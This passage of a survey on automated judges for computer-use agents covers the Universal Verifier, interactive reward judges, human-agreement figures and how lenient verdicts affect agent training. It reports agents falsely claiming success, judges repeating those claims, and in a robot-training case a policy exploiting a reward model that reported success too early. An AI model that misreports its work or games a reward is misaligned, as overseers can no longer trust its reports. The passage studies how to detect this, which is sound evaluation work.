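These studies don't show that pictures are bad for judges in general. The best input probably depends on at least four things:

- **Where the evidence is.** A written trace can show that an agent applied a price filter. It can't show that a shirt is green unless someone or something has described the shirt.
- **How well the model handles many images.** GPT-4o is an old model, and a model that gains nothing from a low-quality recording may still gain from a few sharp screenshots.
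- **How the program selects and resizes the images.** WebJudge and *EVIDENT* both reduce what the model has to search through, but one keeps the selected pictures and the other replaces them with text.
- **Whether the text is reliable.** Some judges in AgentRewardBench's tests repeated an agent's false claims.

Newer judges still have this last problem. *OSReward* (2026) tested a wide range of them on human-labelled attempts from four platforms. Their main failure was accepting incomplete tasks, because they relied more on the agent's text history than on the screen. Removing screenshots might therefore raise a judge's agreement with human labels on easy cases while making it more vulnerable to an agent that falsely reports success.

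### Current trajectory judges

Newer judges, often called verifiers, divide the decision into smaller checks. One of the most thoroughly documented is the Universal Verifier, which Rosset, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents*, built at Microsoft with GPT-5.2. Its main steps are:

1. It writes a list of separate success criteria from the task alone, before it receives the trajectory. As in self-grounded verification, this keeps the agent's behaviour from influencing the criteria.
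2. It rates every screenshot against every criterion and keeps the most relevant ones for each.
3. It scores the criteria once from the actions alone and once with the screenshots, so that a false claim by the agent shows up as a difference between the two.
4. It looks for side effects that the criteria didn't anticipate, such as an unwanted warranty in the cart.
5. It decides whether a reasonable user would consider the task done.

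It also gives a separate score for how well the agent worked. An agent that finds the right product and then reaches a login page can get full marks for its work, but the task still counts as a failure.

Rosset and colleagues compared it with WebJudge on 106 attempts labelled by outside annotators.

| Judge | Failures wrongly passed | Successes missed |
|---|---|---|
| WebJudge, o4-mini | 40% | 12% |
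| WebJudge, GPT-5.2 | 26% | 29% |
| Universal Verifier, GPT-5.2 | 8% | 31% |

A newer model made WebJudge stricter, so it wrongly passed fewer failures but missed more successes. When both used the same model, the Universal Verifier missed about as many successes as WebJudge but wrongly passed far fewer failures. This supports the researchers' claim that the verifier's design matters as well as its model.

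Annotators who had not seen the Universal Verifier's output agreed with it at a kappa of only 0.39. After they saw its verdict and reasons, kappa rose to 0.63. Most of those who changed their minds did so because its output showed a failure they had missed. But persuasive reasons can also lead people to accept a wrong verdict, so the higher kappa is weaker evidence of the verifier's accuracy.

The choice of judge can change a benchmark's results considerably. On WebVoyager, the benchmark's own judge gave a GPT-5 agent a success rate of 90.6% and Fara-7B, a small Microsoft agent, 74.6%. The Universal Verifier gave them 71.0% and 37.9%, which widened the gap between the agents from 16 to 33 points.

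#### A judge that inspects the computer

Screenshots can't settle every task. Shi, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Interactive Reward Agent*, built a judge that investigates the computer after the agent has finished. It proposes conditions for success from the task and the first and last screenshots, and then checks each one with tools that read files and settings or operate the programs. The reward is the share of conditions met:

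r = (1/N) Σᵢ yᵢ

where N is the number of conditions and yᵢ is 1 if condition i holds. An attempt passes if r is above 0.8. With up to five conditions, all must hold, but with six, an attempt can pass with one unmet, because 5/6 ≈ 0.83. In a shopping task, the unmet condition could be the colour.

With GPT-5.5, the interactive judge matched the scripted results on 86.9% of 321 desktop attempts. The same model matched 78.5% when given only the first and last screenshots. In one case, an agent had correctly changed a spreadsheet from the command line, but the window still showed the old values. The screenshot judge marked the attempt as failed, while the interactive judge opened the file and passed it. The interactive judge used about five times as many tokens as the screenshot judge on a typical attempt. The average was about 20 times as many because a few investigations were very long.

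The screenshot judges in this test were too strict. The most accurate of four earlier designs rejected 59 of 171 successful trajectories and accepted 9 of 150 failed ones. This is the opposite of agreement bias, probably because the evidence for success was often in a file the judge could not open. Whether a judge is too lenient or too strict therefore depends on the tasks as well as the model.

On VisualWebArena, an interactive judge could open the wish list or latest order without task-specific code, then examine the product photograph at full size.

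#### Agreement with people in 2026

Two more projects report high agreement between their judges and human labels. *CUA-Universe* (2026) tests agents that use both graphical programs and the command line, and *Hippo* (2026) is a method for improving web agents using their past attempts. The table compares the judges' levels of agreement.

| Judge | Human-labelled sample | Agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
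| *CUA-Universe* | 960 attempts in 16 applications | 97% | 0.94 |
| *Hippo* | 194 web attempts | 94% | 0.89 |
| Shi and colleagues | 100 desktop attempts | 94% | 0.84 |
| Nam and colleagues | 126 web attempts | 91% | 0.86 |
| Rosset and colleagues, outside annotators | 106 web attempts | 88% | 0.58 |
| Rosset and colleagues, in-house annotators | 140 web attempts | 81% | 0.64 |

These figures can't be used to rank the judges, because each comes from different tasks, agents and labelling rules. After the researchers removed six attempts on which the two annotators disagreed or could not decide, the judge in *Hippo* agreed with people on every remaining attempt on the shopping and forum sites, but on only 85% of those on the map site. The Universal Verifier's kappa of 0.58 is low for 88% agreement because only about 17% of the attempts in that test succeeded. Its developers used the 140 in-house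 attempts while designing it, so its result on them may overstate its agreement with people.

In *CUA-Universe*, three annotators checked 480 attempts that the judge had accepted and 480 that it had rejected. Of the accepted ones, 475 were full successes and 5 were partial. Of the rejected ones, 25 (5.2%) were full successes. That isn't the share of successes the judge misses. If it accepted 20% of all attempts, its recall would be

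0.20 × 0.990 / (0.20 × 0.990 + 0.80 × 0.052) ≈ 83%

because the many rejected attempts would contain a fair number of successes.

Older judges' agreement figures can fall sharply on new tests. WebVoyager reported 85% agreement for its judge on 300 of its own tasks. With GPT-4o as its model, the same design reached 74% in Xue and colleagues' test, and 67% and 48% on the Universal Verifier's two sets.

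### When the verdict is used to improve the agent

A lenient judge does more harm when an agent acts on its verdict. Andrade and colleagues called the judge whenever an agent was about to stop. If the judge considered the task unfinished, it wrote feedback and the agent continued. On OSWorld, the judge also intervened every five steps. The robot listed in the table had to assemble a stand and hang a tool on it. If the judge rejected the result, the control program planned the robot's movements again.

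| Tasks | No judge | Ordinary judge | Two-step judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| VisualWebArena | 45% | 46% | 54% |
| OSWorld | 22% | 24% | 27% |
| Robot | 24% | 16% | 32% |

The ordinary judge barely helped on the computer tasks, because it approved many of the attempts that needed correcting. The robot's success rate fell from 24% to 16%, a difference of only four successes in 50 trials. The two-step judge's gains on the computer tasks are averages of three runs, but an appendix to the same paper reports smaller gains of 5 points on VisualWebArena and 2 on OSWorld.

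False fails rarely spoiled the agent's result, because the agent could usually check its work again. The two-step judge wrongly rejected successful work on 7.4% of the VisualWebArena tasks, and the agent then spoiled its result on only 0.8%. In one of those cases, the user would have accepted a result from either Ohio or Pennsylvania, but the judge required the cheapest across both states, and the agent ran out of steps while trying to compare them.

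The researchers also let the agent retry whole tasks, with notes on what had gone wrong. An agent that receives a false pass has no reason to change its approach. Its success rate rose by up to 21 points over three rounds with verdicts from the benchmark's own scripts, and by up to 10 points with the two-step judge. With the ordinary judge, it soon stopped improving.

When a judge selects training examples, its false passes can outnumber the real successes. Suppose an agent succeeds on 20% of its attempts, and a researcher keeps every attempt the judge passes. If each judge's error rates stayed the same as in its tests, the kept attempts would contain the following share of real successes.

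| Judge | Real successes among kept attempts |
|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, ordinary | 30% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, two-step | 42% |
| GPT-5, two-step | 52% |
| Universal Verifier | 68% |

With the first judge, most of the training set would be failures. A weak agent's failures are often easier to recognise, so the real figures might be better, but they could get worse again as the agent improves.

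In reinforcement learning, the agent can also learn to produce whatever the judge wrongly rewards. In *From Demonstrations to Rewards* (2026), a vision-language model that supplied the reward for a simulated robot's assembly task often reported success too early. The predicted reward rose during training, but the robot never completed the task.

More accurate judges can be good enough for training agents. Shi and colleagues trained one desktop agent with OSWorld's scripted rewards and another on the same tasks with their interactive judge's rewards. The first then completed 34.9% of OSWorld's tasks and the second 34.0%. A third agent, trained on automatically generated tasks that had no scripts, completed 33.5%.

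A judge that starts out accurate can still become less accurate over repeated training, because the agent's behaviour moves away from the attempts on which people tested the judge. WebRL, a method for training web agents, addresses this by training its reward model on the current agent's attempts. People also need to update their checks of the judge by labelling attempts it has recently passed.
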